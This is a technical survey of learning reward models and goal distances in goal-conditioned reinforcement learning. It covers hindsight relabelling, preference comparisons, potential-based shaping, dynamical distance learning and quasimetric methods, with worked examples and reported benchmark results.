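# Learning reward models from human preferences in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

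## Goals, distances and preference comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a goal, such as a target position for a box on a table, and must be able to reach whichever goal it gets. It needs a reward that rises as it gets closer to the goal. For many tasks nobody knows how to write such a reward, so researchers train a reward model, a learned function that scores states, actions or longer stretches of behaviour. Some train it on human judgments of which of two options is better. Others learn a distance, the number of steps that separate a state from the goal. The two approaches combine easily, because people can often tell which of two states is closer to the goal.

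### States, rewards and goals

At every step, the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. One complete run is an episode, and the sequence of states and actions in it is a trajectory. The return is the sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward, and a Q-value is the expected return when the first action is also specified. A state's value depends on the policy, and its optimal value is the highest that any policy can achieve.

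A goal-conditioned policy and its value function both take the current state and a goal as inputs. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) pair each goal with a test that a state either passes or fails. For their simulated robot arm, a goal was a point in space, and a state passed if the object was within a fixed tolerance of that point. The agent receives −1 for each step on which the test fails and 0 when it passes. Researchers call this kind of reward sparse because it changes only at success. It is easy to write, and the policy with the highest return is the one that reaches the goal soonest.

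Early in training, the agent acts more or less at random and rarely reaches the goal. With no discounting, every failed episode of 50 steps has a return of −50, whether the agent nearly reached the goal or went the wrong way throughout. A learning algorithm improves a policy by favouring actions that led to higher returns, but the failed episodes all have the same return. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, add that even after a lucky success, the agent still has to work out which of its steps mattered. In their robot-arm experiments with a sparse reward, the runs that reached the goal by chance quickly converged to the optimal policy, while many others received no reward throughout training.

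Reaching a goal by exploration can be hard even in a toy problem where the state is a string of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is another string. With 40 bits there are about 1.1 trillion states, and an episode of 40 steps visits at most 41 of them. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that a standard deep Q-network (a neural network that estimates Q-values) solved the problem only up to 13 bits. They argue that rewarding the agent for visiting new states would not help much, because the space is too large to search.

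### Hindsight relabelling

The remedy was to change the goal after the episode. Suppose the agent was trying to reach string g but ended at some other string. The episode failed to reach g, but it shows how to reach the string where it ended. So the algorithm stores every transition twice, once with the original goal and once with the episode's final state as the goal, and recomputes the rewards for the second copy. The last step of the relabelled episode then earns 0 instead of −1. Relabelling is valid because the goal influenced which actions the agent chose but not how the environment responded to them. It requires an off-policy learning algorithm, which can learn from actions that a different policy chose. With relabelling, the same network solved the problem with 50 bits.

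The final state is only one possible substitute. In the variant that worked best, the algorithm draws several substitute goals from states visited later in the same episode. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested this on three simulated robot-arm tasks: pushing a box, sliding a puck to a target out of reach, and picking up a box and holding it in the air. Their base algorithm solved none of the tasks without relabelling and solved all three almost perfectly with it. Four or eight substitute goals per transition gave the best results. Beyond eight, performance fell because too little of the stored data still had its original goal. Vazaios (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, found a similar trade-off when applying the method to AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with tree search. The agent struggled with too few relabelled samples and became less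 stable with too many.

Relabelling has largely removed the need for a hand-made distance reward in problems of this kind, but it requires a program that can decide whether any given state satisfies any given goal. Such a program is trivial to write for bit strings and box positions, but writing one is most of the problem for a goal like "the kitchen is tidy". Relabelling provides no information about which kitchens a person would call tidy.

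### Value as a distance

The reward of −1 per step has a convenient property. Assume that the environment is deterministic, so that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and leave out discounting. A trajectory that reaches the goal after k steps then has a return of −k. The best policy makes k as small as possible, so the optimal value is

V(s, g) = −d(s, g),

where d(s, g) is the number of steps on the shortest path from s to g. Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry from Finite-Time Reachability*, take this identity as their starting point. An agent that knows the distance knows how to act: it picks whichever action leads to the state with the smallest remaining distance.

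With discounting, the value is no longer proportional to the distance d, but d can still be recovered from it. The d penalties add up to −(1 + γ + … + γᵈ⁻¹), which equals −(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ). If the agent instead receives 1 on arrival and 0 before, the optimal value is γᵈ. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) uses both forms and defines the temporal distance as the d recovered from the value. Both forms flatten out for distant goals. At γ = 0.99 and −1 per step, a goal 10 steps away has a value of −9.6 and one 100 steps away has −63.4, but goals at 500 and 1,000 steps have −99.3 and −100.0. Even small errors in a network's value estimates therefore make it hard to distinguish one distant goal from another. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026), which extends relabelling from single states to sets of acceptable ones, includes a simple method whose value converts more directly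 to distance. The value runs from −1 to 0, and multiplying its magnitude by the longest permitted task length gives a predicted number of remaining steps.

This distance differs from the distance on a map. Suppose a corridor has four cells in a row, numbered 1 to 4. The agent can move freely between 1 and 2 and between 3 and 4, but the door between 2 and 3 opens only towards 3. A side passage leads from cell 4 back to cell 1 in four steps. The distance from 2 to 3 is 1, but to get from 3 to 2 the agent has to go to 4, take the passage to 1 and then step to 2, which makes 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. The map distance is the same in both directions, so an agent that used it to reach cell 2 could get stuck at the door in cell 3, where the map distance to the goal is only 1.

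The distance d still satisfies the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), because going from x to z by way of y can never be shorter than the shortest route from x to z. A function that obeys this inequality, is never negative and is zero from any point to itself is a quasimetric. An ordinary metric must also be symmetric. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) prove in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* that the negated optimal value of a goal-reaching problem is always a quasimetric, and that every quasimetric is the negated optimal value of some such problem. So a network whose architecture permits only quasimetrics excludes many incorrect distance functions without excluding the correct one.

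The triangle inequality holds for optimal values, but Wang and colleagues warn that it need not hold for the values of a particular policy. Suppose a policy takes one step from state 1 to state 2 when its goal is 2, and one step from state 2 to state 3 when its goal is 3, but takes ten steps to get from state 1 to state 3 when its goal is 3. Its distance from 1 to 3 is then 10, which is more than the sum of its distances from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. Any method that estimates distance by counting the steps an agent took measures the agent's policy as well as the environment.

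### Scores from comparisons

A distance to the goal is useful once there is a goal to measure from. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as tasks where it is unclear how to construct a reward from a robot's sensors. People can still recognise the better of two attempts, and the Bradley-Terry model, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons, turns such judgements into scores. It gives each option a score r and assumes that a person prefers A to B with probability

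P(A ≻ B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose the scores are negative distances, A is one step from the goal, and B is three steps away. The scores are then −1 and −3, their difference is 2, and the probability of preferring A is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. Scores of −101 and −103 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference.

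To learn the scores, one starts with a neural network that assigns them and adjusts it until it predicts the answers that people gave. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −Σ [ μ log P(A ≻ B) + (1 − μ) log P(B ≻ A) ],

where the sum runs over all comparisons and μ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B and 0.5 for a tie. In the example, a person who picks A adds 0.13 to the loss, and one who picks B adds 2.13. Expected answers hardly move the network and surprising ones move it a lot. That is sensible if the surprise carries information, and a weakness if the person clicked the wrong button.

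Christiano and colleagues scaled this idea up to deep reinforcement learning. Their procedure runs three processes at the same time. As the agent acts in its environment, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the reward predicted by the current reward model. The system also picks pairs of segments (short stretches of trajectory) from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person as clips of one to two seconds. The person prefers one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The reward model trains on all the answers so far, scoring each segment by the sum of the predicted rewards of its steps. As the policy changes, the person sees new kinds of behaviour to judge.

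Later systems still use some details of the original one. The researchers trained several reward models at once and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most, though this worsened results on some tasks. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This assumption lowers the probability in the example from 0.88 to 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.05, or about 0.84. It also caps the probability at 0.95, however large the gap in scores, so a single careless answer about an obvious pair distorts the reward model less.

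With 700 human comparisons per task, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched training on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks, although the curves for human labels come from single runs. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. When the researchers collected all the labels at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies went on indefinitely. In the robotics tasks, showing people single frames instead of clips would have required significantly more comparisons for the same result.

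### Reward or potential

One way to use a model's estimate of the distance to the goal is to make its negative the reward, R(s, g) = −d(s, g). *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes this as a standard remedy for sparse rewards. If d is the exact number of remaining steps in a deterministic environment, the shortest path remains optimal under the new reward, because no single action can reduce the distance by more than one and the shortest path therefore has the lowest possible distance at every step.

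An inexact distance offers no such protection, because the agent optimises its errors too. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried a range of rewards based on the straight-line distance between object and target, but no agent trained on them solved any of the three robot tasks, with or without relabelling. They suggest that this happened because the distance reward differs from the actual criterion of success, and because it penalises clumsy early attempts, so that some agents learned not to touch the box at all.

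The other way keeps the original reward and adds a hint. Let Φ(s), the potential, be any score of states, for instance −d(s, g) for a fixed goal. For each move from s to s′ the agent receives an additional

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this addition leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever Φ is. They also proved a converse: apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of change may make a worse policy optimal, unless one knows more about the environment. One line shows why the additions are harmless, since over an episode of n steps they telescope:

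[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials between the first and last states cancel, because each is added once and subtracted once. If Φ is zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent's actions can't change the starting state.

Klassen's lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), show what happens without the minus term. A bicycle receives a reward of −1 for every step and 100 at the goal. Suppose it also receives a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, with no penalty for stepping away. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the bicycle gains 1 on every round trip and does best to circle for ever. With a potential, the step back loses a further 3, and the round trip totals −2, as it did without the bonus. Randløv and Alstrøm reported similar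 behaviour in 1998. Their simulated cyclist, which was rewarded for driving towards the goal but not penalised for driving away, rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The proof also helps in choosing a potential. Shaping turns the optimal value V into V − Φ, so a potential equal to V would leave a value of zero everywhere and almost nothing to learn. When the agent receives −1 per step until it reaches the goal, V is the negative shortest-path distance, so the negative of a learned distance is a natural candidate for the potential. Equivalently, as Wiewiora argues in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, an agent given these shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with Φ as its estimate of the Q-values.

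The guarantee concerns which policy is best and implies little about how an agent finds it. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents that could see only a small part of a 9 × 9 grid, where a line of lava with a single gap blocked the way to the goal. They scored each method by its average success over the course of training, from 0 to 1. The sparse reward alone scored 0.56. Adding a potential based on straight-line distance gave 0.45, which was not clearly different, while one based on shortest-path distance gave 0.84. With a bonus that rewarded progress but never penalized retreat, agents learned nothing in any of the 20 runs across this grid and an easier one.

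Shaping also had side effects. Because the potential is negative near the lava and zero once the episode ends, falling in earns a positive shaping reward. Under the straight-line potential, this is about +0.5 halfway along, compared with 0.12 for the best ordinary step. The bonus cancels out over a full episode, but an agent early in training has not learned this, and 53% of early training episodes ended in lava, compared with 23% under the sparse reward. On the easier grid, with an even narrower view, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, while every sparse run did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar could not explain this. Two small grids and ten runs per condition are limited evidence for the size of these effects, though the shortest-path potential kept its advantage in the lava task with the narrower view.

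Using a learned score as a potential makes learning more tolerant of errors in the score. Müller and Kudenko trained a Bradley-Terry score on comparisons of camera images, judged by a vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text) instead of a human. The model's answers were correct between 48% and 75% of the time, depending on the task. Used as a potential, the score sped up learning over the sparse reward in all five tasks of their main comparison. Adding a similar score directly to the reward hindered learning in three of them. In a separate door-opening test, agents still learned to earn the sparse reward when a simulated judge gave the wrong answer every time.

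Shaping preserves the optimal policy of an underlying reward, so it cannot replace that reward. In these experiments, the underlying reward came from a program that checked whether the object had reached its goal position. Where nobody can write such a check, the learned score has to serve as the reward itself, and its errors can then change which policy is optimal.

### What a person may compare

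Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, sort preferences by whether the judge compares actions, states or trajectories. For an agent with goals, the main options are these:

- Two states, usually as images. The judge needs no opinion about individual actions, and the question can be as simple as which state is closer to the goal.
- Two segments, as in the clips of 2017. They show movement, which a still image hides, but they may stop well before anything is achieved.
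- Two whole trajectories. The outcome is in plain view, but it is hard to tell which steps deserve the credit. Yu, Wu and Ke (2025), in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, still use the Bradley-Terry formula and the cross-entropy loss here, with a program that judges which trajectory came closer to passing a set of tests.
- Two subgoals, meaning intermediate states that the agent might aim for next on the way to a distant goal.

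An answer to any of these questions may express a goal preference or a behaviour preference. A goal preference is about which outcome the agent should reach, or which state is closer to that outcome. A behaviour preference is about how the agent should act along the way, whatever the outcome.

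## Dynamical distance learning from preferences

The simplest way to use a goal preference is to let a person choose the goal and leave the rest to the agent. *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach. Periodically, a person looks at images of the final states from the agent's latest episodes and picks the one closest to what they want. The agent then practises reaching that state, with a reward based on a distance it learns from its own experience. Practice produces new final states, some closer to what the person wants, and the person picks again.

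Each answer from the person replaces the current goal, and the learned distance provides all the information about how to reach it. The answers do not train a reward model, so the method does not use the Bradley-Terry model.

### Counting steps

The dynamical distance from state s to state s′ is the expected number of steps that the policy π took to get from one to the other, counted only over episodes in which it visited both in that order:

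d^π(s, s′) = E[ j − i | sᵢ = s, sⱼ = s′, j ≥ i ].

Here i and j are the step numbers at which the episode passed through s and s′. The full definition allows each step to have its own cost and discounts later steps, but Hartikainen and colleagues set every cost and the discount factor to 1 in their experiments.

A neural network can learn this quantity by ordinary regression. The algorithm takes a recent episode, picks a random step i and a random later step j, and compares the network's output for the two states with the number of steps that actually separated them. The loss is

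L(ψ) = ½ E[ (d_ψ(sᵢ, sⱼ) − (j − i))² ],

where ψ stands for the network's weights. The output that minimises a squared error is the average, so with enough data the network approaches the expected number of steps. An episode of 200 steps contains 20,100 pairs of an earlier and a later state, and all of them are usable whether or not the agent got anywhere near its goal.

This convenience has two drawbacks. An episode of T steps can't contain a pair more than T steps apart, so the network underestimates long distances. Hartikainen and colleagues did not find this to be a major problem. The distance also describes the current policy, so the training data have to be recent. This requirement was loose in practice. On the robot hand described below, the pool of data for the distance held 100,000 samples, as many as the steps the agent took over all ten human queries. *Self-supervised Learning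 of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which appeared in the same month, includes a variant that avoids this requirement by learning from random walks that start where the agent's trajectories end. The paper uses the distance in a method that generates practice goals, with no human choices.

### The algorithm

Learning alternates between distance evaluation, which fits the distance function to the current policy, and policy improvement, which changes the policy to reduce the distance.

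1. The agent runs its current policy for one episode and stores the trajectory.
2. The distance network takes a fixed number of gradient steps on the regression loss, using recent trajectories.
3. The algorithm sets the goal g. If a query is due, the person chooses a new one. Otherwise the last choice stands.
4. The policy takes a number of gradient steps to minimise the expected sum of γᵗ d(sₜ, g) over the episode. In other words, it receives −d(sₜ, g) as its reward at every step.

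For the last step, Hartikainen and colleagues used soft actor-critic, a standard off-policy algorithm that also encourages some randomness in the agent's actions.

In simulation, each query offered the final states of the last five episodes. On the real robot, it offered the final states of the last ten episodes and also the current goal, so the person could keep that goal. The person answered by typing the number of an image.

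The person can choose only from states that the agent has already reached. Practising reaching these states again helps with exploration. Random actions from the starting position rarely lead far, but an agent that first goes quickly to the best state so far and then acts randomly has a much better chance of finding something new. Hartikainen and colleagues therefore made the agent act at random for the last tenth of every episode. Suppose the task is to turn a valve by 180 degrees and the best episode so far reached 40. The person picks that image, the agent learns to reach 40 degrees quickly, and some of its random movements there turn the valve to 50 or 60, which the person can then choose at the next query.

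### A distance that ignores failure

The definition counts only episodes that reached the second state, which causes problems when actions have uncertain results. Hartikainen and colleagues give an example with two routes to a goal. The short route has one intermediate state, a. From a, the agent reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise falls into a trap it can never leave. The long route has two intermediate states, b and c, and always reaches the goal.

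Every episode that got from a to the goal did so in one step. The dynamical distance from a is therefore 1, whether p is 0.99 or 0.01, because the average excludes failed episodes. From the start, the goal is 2 steps away by the short route and 3 by the long one. An agent that greedily minimises the distance therefore takes the short route at every value of p, even at p = 0.01, where it fails 99 times out of 100.

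Akella (2023), in *Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, calculates how much return this can lose. The agent chooses between one risky step and two safe ones, and receives −1 for every step it spends away from the goal. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.1, the safe route has a value of −1.99 and the risky one −90.1. The gap grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The regressed distance looks like the value of a goal-reaching task with the sign reversed, but it measures how long the trip took given that it succeeded.

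### Does adding up the distances help?

To address this, Hartikainen and colleagues use the distance as a reward instead of as a value. The agent minimises the total of the distances at all the states it passes through, rather than moving to whichever state has the smallest distance. Falling into the trap should therefore add to that total at every remaining step.

Whether it does depends on the distance from the trap to the goal. No episode visits the trap and then the goal, so the definition averages over an empty set and the distance is undefined. The regression's training data contains no such pair either. The network still outputs a number D for the pair, but D comes from whatever the network learned about other pairs of states.

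The effect of D is easy to calculate. Leave out discounting, and suppose that n steps of the episode remain once the agent is in the trap. After the start, which both routes share, the short route costs 1 at state a and then, with probability 1 − p, a further nD. The long route costs 2 at b and 1 at c. The agent therefore prefers the safe route only if

(1 − p) n D > 2.

In a 200-step episode with p = 0.5, this requires a D of only about 0.02, so the remedy will work unless the network places the trap extremely close to the goal. But if the episode ends when the agent falls into the trap, n is zero, and the risky route scores better at every p. Roboticists commonly stop an episode after a failure, which would remove the penalty here.

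An appendix to the paper gives a general argument for the remedy. The argument is that, with a cost of 0 for the goal and terminal states and 1 for all others, the agent minimises a sum in which the step at time t has weight t + 1. Later steps therefore have more weight, so long unsuccessful trajectories dominate the total and the agent avoids them.

The argument does not resolve the problem in the example. Its derivation averages over everything the policy might do next, whether or not it reaches the goal, and so drops the condition that caused the problem. It also assumes that the agent always reaches the goal fairly quickly, which is false for an agent in a trap. The paper also describes the trap as an absorbing terminal state. If the cost there is therefore 0, the weighted sum is 1 + 2 = 3 for the short route and 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 for the long one, and the agent takes the risky short route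 whatever p is. The conclusion holds only if the agent keeps incurring a cost in the trap, which the argument was supposed to show.

A second appendix proves a more useful result for deterministic environments. If the distances are exact, a policy that minimises their discounted sum never takes longer than the old policy to reach the goal, and improvement stops only when every route is a shortest one. Suppose the old policy needs K steps from some state, so the distances along its route run from K down to 1. A new policy that took longer would have to be further from the goal than the old one at every later step, because if it were ever as close, it could still finish in K steps. Its discounted sum would then be larger, so it could not be the best policy. The proof covers only states from which the old policy reaches the goal, so it excludes traps, which have no finite distance.

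### A robot hand and ten choices

The main experiment used a real robotic hand with nine joints, which had to turn a valve by 180 degrees. A person answered one query every 10,000 steps, ten in all, during the first four hours of an eight-hour run. Hartikainen and colleagues ran the experiment once with the hand's state as the input and once with 32 × 32 pixel camera images. In both cases the hand learned the task, and the final angle of the valve was about as accurate as with soft actor-critic trained on a manually designed, shaped reward.

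Results were also comparable to those of VICE (variational inverse control with events), which trains a classifier to recognise the desired outcome and uses it as the reward. VICE needed 20 images of the goal before training began. To provide these, someone has to turn the valve to the right position and photograph it, whereas choosing among existing images takes one keystroke and can be done remotely. This saves labour, but the experiment covers only one task, and its outcome is easy to judge from a picture.

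The researchers then repeated the task in simulation and changed one part of the method at a time.

- With greedy minimisation of the distance instead of the cumulative sum, the agent failed to learn from either states or images.
- With a temporal-difference update instead of regression, it also failed on both. Such an update doesn't count the steps between two states. It adjusts the estimate at one state towards one plus the estimate at the next, so errors can pass from state to state.
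- With a reward of −1 per step and hindsight relabelling, but the same human-chosen goals, it learned from states and failed on images.

The simulated environments were deterministic, so the first result does not confirm the two-path example, which relies on a short cut that succeeds with probability p. Hartikainen and colleagues write that they do not fully understand why the cumulative sum works better in these environments. One possible explanation is that greedy choices depend on tiny differences between neighbouring states, which a network trained on step counts from 0 to 200 may not get right.

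The failure on images may have to do with how much a goal image specifies. Andrychowicz and colleagues used an object's position as the goal, so whoever wrote the task had already decided that nothing else mattered. An image of the valve contains 3,072 numbers and also shows the fingers. A person who picks the image for the valve's angle unintentionally asks the agent to put its fingers in the same place too, and the dynamical distance includes the time that takes.

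### Running with fewer queries

Dynamical distance learning was also compared with the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues on four more simulated tasks. Three were locomotion tasks that required running or hopping forward, and the fourth required balancing a double pendulum on a cart. A program replaced the person and, in the locomotion tasks, always chose the state furthest forward. Dynamical distance learning used 100 queries on each locomotion task and one on the pendulum, where the goal is the starting state. The 2017 method used 750 per task. Dynamical distance learning learned faster and reached a higher final score on every task except Hopper, which uses a one-legged robot.

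The ratio of 100 to 750 overstates the difference. In each query of the new method, a person chooses one state out of five, which implies four pairwise comparisons, so the 100 queries contain 400. The choices were also between final states, which show how far the robot got, while the older method compares two stretches of behaviour. The two systems used different reinforcement learning algorithms as well. The new one used soft actor-critic, while the 2017 system learned only from data its current policy had just collected, which usually takes more experience. Hartikainen and colleagues acknowledge this and plot the older method's final score after 20 million steps, but a fair test would have run both kinds of query with the same algorithm.

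The result for Ant, a four-legged robot, is also incomplete. When the researchers submitted the paper, they noted that the Ant run was still in progress and promised the complete curve for the final version. The version published at a 2020 conference has the same note.

In a variant without human input, the algorithm always set its goal to the state with the greatest estimated distance from the start. The simulated robots still learned to travel a long way, though in different directions in different runs. In the running tasks, then, the robots could learn to move from the distance estimates alone, and the preferences were mainly needed to choose a direction.

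The method is also poorly suited to running, as the researchers say, because "as far as possible" is not a state, so the person has to keep choosing a goal just beyond the last one. Nor can the person express a preference about behaviour, such as running without stumbling, because a choice between final states gives no information about how the agent should reach them.

### Probabilities instead of step counts

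One obvious fix for the two-path problem is to include the failures and give them a very large distance, but this is awkward to do with an ordinary network. As *Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019) explains, with a reward of −1 per step, the true value of an unreachable goal is minus infinity, which such a network cannot output. Limiting the output to a fixed range made training difficult, so the method divides the possible distances into bins and has the network estimate a probability for each.

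Akella adds that an agent can't easily collect examples of unreachable goals, because it might have reached a state if it had been given more time. Bins don't solve the problem on their own either if their probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose that one action leads to the goal after exactly one step with probability 0.01 and never otherwise, while another takes the agent to the goal and keeps it there. Given that the agent is at the goal at some point, the first action has an average distance of 1 and the second a larger one, so the first looks better even though it fails 99% of the time.

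Akella's solution is to estimate a separate probability of being at the goal after each number of steps, without requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. An action that usually fails then has a low probability for every number of steps. On simulated robot-arm tasks, agents that used these estimates had good success rates, while agents that used regressed distances as values failed at almost all the tasks. This agrees with Hartikainen and colleagues' own greedy ablation but does not test their cumulative remedy. However, maximising the chance of being at the goal gave Akella's agents little incentive to get there sooner.

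Regressed distances, like the values of a particular policy, can break the triangle inequality. Akella shows that this happens even in a process with no choices. From state 1, the process moves to state 2 with probability p and otherwise takes a detour that reaches state 6 in three steps. From state 2, it reaches state 6 in one step with probability p and otherwise gets stuck. The distances from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 6 are both 1. But at p = 0.5, a third of the successful trips from 1 to 6 take two steps and two thirds take three, so the distance from 1 to 6 is about 2.67. The distances through state 2 add up to only 2 because they leave out the trips that get stuck there.

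### Quasimetric reinforcement learning

The experiments on the estimators below did not use human preferences. Training used mostly recorded data, and a benchmark or an experimenter supplied the goals. The results show which distances help an agent reach a given goal, but not how well any of them would work when the goals come from human preferences.

Wang and colleagues, who proved that optimal goal-reaching values are quasimetrics, also proposed a way to learn them, called quasimetric reinforcement learning. It uses a network that can represent only quasimetrics and, as Yamada and colleagues summarise it, solves the problem

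maximise the average of d(s, g), subject to d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every recorded step from s to s′.

The objective spreads all pairs of states as far apart as possible, while the constraint keeps neighbouring states close. Suppose one recorded episode goes from A to B to C and another from C to D. No episode goes from A to D, but the triangle inequality limits that distance to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If there is no shorter chain of recorded steps, maximisation raises the distance to exactly 3. The learned distance thus accounts for routes that combine parts of different episodes, which researchers call stitching. Regression on j − i cannot do this directly, since it uses only pairs from the same episode.

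The method also gives the trap a large distance D to the goal, as the cumulative remedy requires. No recorded step leads out of the trap, so no constraint limits this distance, and the objective makes it large. But the method is still too optimistic about the short route. If the agent got from a to the goal even once, the constraint limits that distance to 1, regardless of how often the same action failed. Quasimetric reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is deterministic, and in the two-path example it is as optimistic as the dynamical distance.

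### Successor distances

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, define a distance that accounts for failure and still obeys the triangle inequality. Let the agent act for a random number of steps, continuing after each one with probability γ, and let P(s → g) be the probability that it is then at g. The successor distance is

d(s, g) = min over policies of log [ P(g → g) / P(s → g) ].

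The numerator, the probability of being at g after starting there, makes the distance from a state to itself zero. If the agent can stay at the goal, the numerator is 1. If it also reaches the goal after exactly H steps every time, P(s → g) is γᴴ, and the distance is H log(1/γ), which is proportional to the number of steps.

In the two-path example, P is pγ² by the short route and γ³ by the long one. Converted back into steps, the long route has a length of 3 and the short one a length of

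2 + log(1/p) / log(1/γ).

With γ = 0.99, this distance is about 12.5 steps at p = 0.9 and 71 steps at p = 0.5. The trap is infinitely far from the goal, as it should be. The two routes are equally good when p = γ, so the agent takes the risky route only if that route succeeds more than 99% of the time. A person who picks a goal image doesn't specify how long a delay they would accept to avoid a 1% chance of failure, so whoever sets γ decides this for them.

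Myers and colleagues learn the distance through contrastive learning, training a network to distinguish states that came later in the same trajectory from states drawn at random. The network's output estimates log P(s → g) up to a term that depends only on g. Subtracting the output for g paired with itself removes that term. The formal guarantee concerns the best policy, but the learned distance reflects whichever policy collected the training data.

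Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, try to close that gap. Their method, temporal metric distillation (TMD), starts from the contrastive estimate and adds three conditions. The distance must obey the triangle inequality, which the network's architecture ensures. Committing to an action must take no time, so the distance from a state to that state combined with any action is zero. Together, these two conditions mean that a state can't be further from the goal than its best action is. The third condition ties each action to its results:

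exp(−d((s, a), g)) = γ E[ exp(−d(s′, g)) ],

where the average runs over the states s′ that may follow. Because exp(−d) behaves like a probability, an outcome with no route to the goal contributes 0 to the average, whereas in an average of distances it would contribute infinity. Myers and colleagues prove that enforcing the conditions exactly leads to the optimal distance, provided the data cover all states and actions.

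They tested TMD on OGBench, a set of simulated tasks in which agents learn from recorded data and then have to reach given goals. Three of the tasks use mazes with random teleporters, the benchmark's closest match to the two-path problem. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts. CMD, contrastive metric distillation, is the 2024 method, and implicit value learning estimates values without treating them as distances.

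| Maze with teleporters | Quasimetric RL | CMD | TMD | Implicit value learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, short recorded segments | 8.6 | 15.7 | 29.3 | 44.4 |
| Ant, exploratory data | 2.3 | 0.2 | 49.6 | 32.0 |
| Ant from images, short recorded segments | 1.4 | 36.0 | 38.5 | 1.4 |

TMD does better than quasimetric reinforcement learning in all three, as the theory predicts. CMD also has a guarantee for random environments, but it scored close to zero on the exploratory data, where the recorded behaviour is far from optimal and a distance that describes that behaviour is of little use. The theory does not explain every result, since implicit value learning has no triangle inequality and clearly did best with the point robot.

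### Longer journeys

TMD's third condition connects each state only to the next one, so information about a goal thousands of steps away propagates slowly. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025) speeds this up with multistep quasimetric estimation, which picks a waypoint w k steps ahead in the same recorded trajectory and moves exp(−d((s, a), g)) towards γᵏ exp(−d(w, g)). The main design choice is k, which is sometimes 1 and sometimes a random larger number.

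In the largest standard maze with a simulated humanoid and short recorded segments, the method succeeded in 26.5% of attempts, compared with 6.3% for TMD, as reported in its own paper. The success rate was 0% with k fixed at 1 and 1.7% with k fixed at 50. Zheng and colleagues also built a maze 50% larger, where a journey can take 4,000 steps. Of the four methods they compared there, only theirs ever reached its goals after training on segments just four metres long.

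They also trained a real robot arm on recordings of single tasks, such as putting one object on a plate, and then gave it a goal image that required up to four such tasks in a row. The arm completed some of the hardest sequences, as did one of the three rival methods. As in the valve experiment, a single image defines the goal, but here the experimenters supplied it. The longer jumps also weaken the theory because they follow the recorded behaviour, so the proof guarantees only a policy at least as good as the one that collected the data, not an optimal one.

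Yamada and colleagues (2026) changed the constraint in quasimetric reinforcement learning. The original limits the distance only along recorded steps, which are sparse. Their method, ReQRL, first estimates from the data where the agent could get to within k steps. It then requires the learned distance to fall by k along the best of these movements and by no more than k along any other. Looking several steps ahead matters because some movements can't be made in a single instant. A car can't move directly sideways, for example, but it can end up beside where it started by turning, driving forward, turning back and reversing. A constraint over several steps can therefore limit the sideways distance, which a constraint on single instants leaves free. Near a wall, a further constraint keeps the distance from falling toward it, so that the agent does not try to go through.

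ReQRL improves greatly on the original. With a simulated ant in the largest maze and long recorded trajectories, success rose from 0% to 77%. With the humanoid and short segments, it rose from 0% to 79% in the same kind of maze where Zheng and colleagues reported 26.5%. A method that searches a graph of recorded states did slightly better there, with 83%. But when Yamada and colleagues put a simulated car in the largest maze, that method succeeded 40% of the time against 60% for ReQRL with long trajectories, and 31% against 45% with short segments.

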